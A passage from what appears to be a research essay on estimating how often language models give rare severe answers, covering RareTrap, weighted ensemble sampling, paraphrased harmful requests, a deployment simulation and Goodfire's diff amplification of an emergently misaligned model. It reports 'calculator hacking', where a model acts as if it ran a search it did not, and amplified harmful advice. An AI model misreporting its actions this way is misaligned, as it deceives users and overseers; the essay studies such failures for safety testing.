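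The final step in this example shows how extrapolating from milder levels can fail. Between the first two levels, roughly doubling the length made answers ten times rarer. If that trend had continued, fewer than one answer in a million would have reached 20,000 tokens, an estimate about 5,000 times too low. Presumably, once a model begins to repeat itself, it often continues until something stops it. This is like switching, where moderate answers are of little use for predicting how often the extreme mode takes over. RareTrap avoids the error because it measures each step instead of assuming a curve.

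The published figures also allow a small test of whether long answers predict extremely long ones. Ten models received random prompts built with the same small Qwen model. Three reached 20,000 tokens so often that RareTrap needed no milder level. For the other seven, the table compares the length that a tenth of answers reached with the estimated share that reached 20,000 tokens.

| Model | Length reached by the longest tenth | Answers of 20,000 tokens or more |
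|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 330 | 0.39% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 637 | 0.93% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1,336 | 1.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,425 | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,839 | 9.0% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 2,035 | 0.13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7,070 | 7.2% |

Six of the seven models rank in almost the same order by the length of their moderately long answers as by how often they ran on to 20,000 tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The exception is Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which ranks second worst by length but ran on to 20,000 tokens least often. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.39. Length is also a poor predictor of how large the differences between models are. Mistral's moderately long answers were only 1.3 times as long as GPT-OSS's, but it ran on to 20,000 tokens five times as often.

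Eshra and colleagues tested RareTrap only on runaway length and repetition, not on harm. Both have a natural scale, so the method can approach the extreme in small steps. The strength of a misaligned answer might provide a similar scale, if the judge can distinguish enough levels. The gravity of the harm is harder to approach this way, because small changes to a prompt that elicits an answer involving a pyramid scheme don't necessarily lead towards one that elicits an answer involving murder. The test prompts were also random strings of tokens, and building them with a different model sometimes changed the estimate by up to a factor of 100.

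### Measuring mild and severe answers in one run

A precursor test needs both the mild and severe rates, and a method tuned to severe answers may get the mild rate wrong. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using a small story-writing model and a toxicity score. Their method samples only from the original model. It pauses many answers partway through, copies those in under-represented groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the total probability stays the same.

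In about a million direct samples from one story opening, 28.9 stories per 100,000 had a toxicity score of 3 or more and 4.4 had a score of 5 or more, so the severe share was 15%. Angell and colleagues' method, tuned to a score of 5, estimated the severe rate well but underestimated the rate at 3 or more by 58%, which implies a severe share of 37%. The best-performing version of Liu and colleagues' method implied 15%, the same as the direct count.

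This example comes from one story opening and a model with 33 million parameters, and repeated runs of the new method can vary a lot. On another opening, with a severe rate of about 1 in 100,000, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the rate. But the example shows that measuring a severe share with importance sampling can go wrong if the less safe model covers the severe answers but not the mild ones.

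### Rates in real conversations

Most of these methods estimate a rate for one prompt, but the rate in deployment depends on what people ask and how they phrase it. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. For the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, it was 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is too small to check by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones, but the gap shows that the rate for one phrasing may be a poor guide to the rate in deployment.

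OpenAI's deployment simulation deals with this by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with its rates after release. The largest miss was "calculator hacking", where the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

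Most of that error came from differences between the test setup and the live product, not from the choice of conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model predicted the rates about as accurately overall. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

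None of this helps with a failure too rare to appear in the simulation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Mildly misaligned answers could help identify those conversations. Suppose severe answers occur once in a million replies, and 80% of them come from the 1% of conversations where the model also tends to give mild ones. An ordinary simulation of a million replies would contain one severe answer on average. If half the replies came from the risky 1%, the simulation would contain about 40, and the tester could scale that count down to estimate the true rate.

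With this method, the tester uses mild answers to choose which conversations to sample more heavily, but still measures the severe rate by counting severe answers. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a fixed ratio of mild to severe answers. If mild answers are a poor guide to severe ones, the tester mainly wastes effort, provided they also sample the other conversations. Severe answers in those other conversations could still be too rare to appear in the sample, so unknown triggers remain a problem.

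### Emergently misaligned models

Nobody seems to have tried any of these estimation methods on models with emergent misalignment. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) comes closest. The company fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then amplified the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original at each token, much as ALE does. With 5% bad advice, about 1 in 10,000 answers to the user who has had enough of their husband was harmful before amplification, compared with 1 in 30 after it.

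Goodfire presents this as a way to find bad behaviour, not to measure how common it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction between finding a failure and estimating its probability. The amplified answers also don't show what share of harmful answers would be severe without amplification. Of six harmful answers that Goodfire picked at random, five were poor or spiteful relationship advice and one told the user to get a gun. Without amplification, the severe share should be the same if amplification works by switching, but is probably lower if it works by shifting.

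Reweighting could help to decide between these, because researchers can compute the probability of each answer under both the amplified and the fine-tuned model. They could estimate the mild and severe rates at each dose of bad advice, then repeat the experiment with other training data and seeds. At a severe rate of 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to sample about 300,000 answers per model to see 30 severe ones directly. If reweighting saved as much sampling here as Angell and colleagues found, 15,000 to 30,000 answers would give similar precision. That would make it practical to test dozens of models, although researchers would still need large direct counts for a few of them to check that amplification had not missed the most serious answers.
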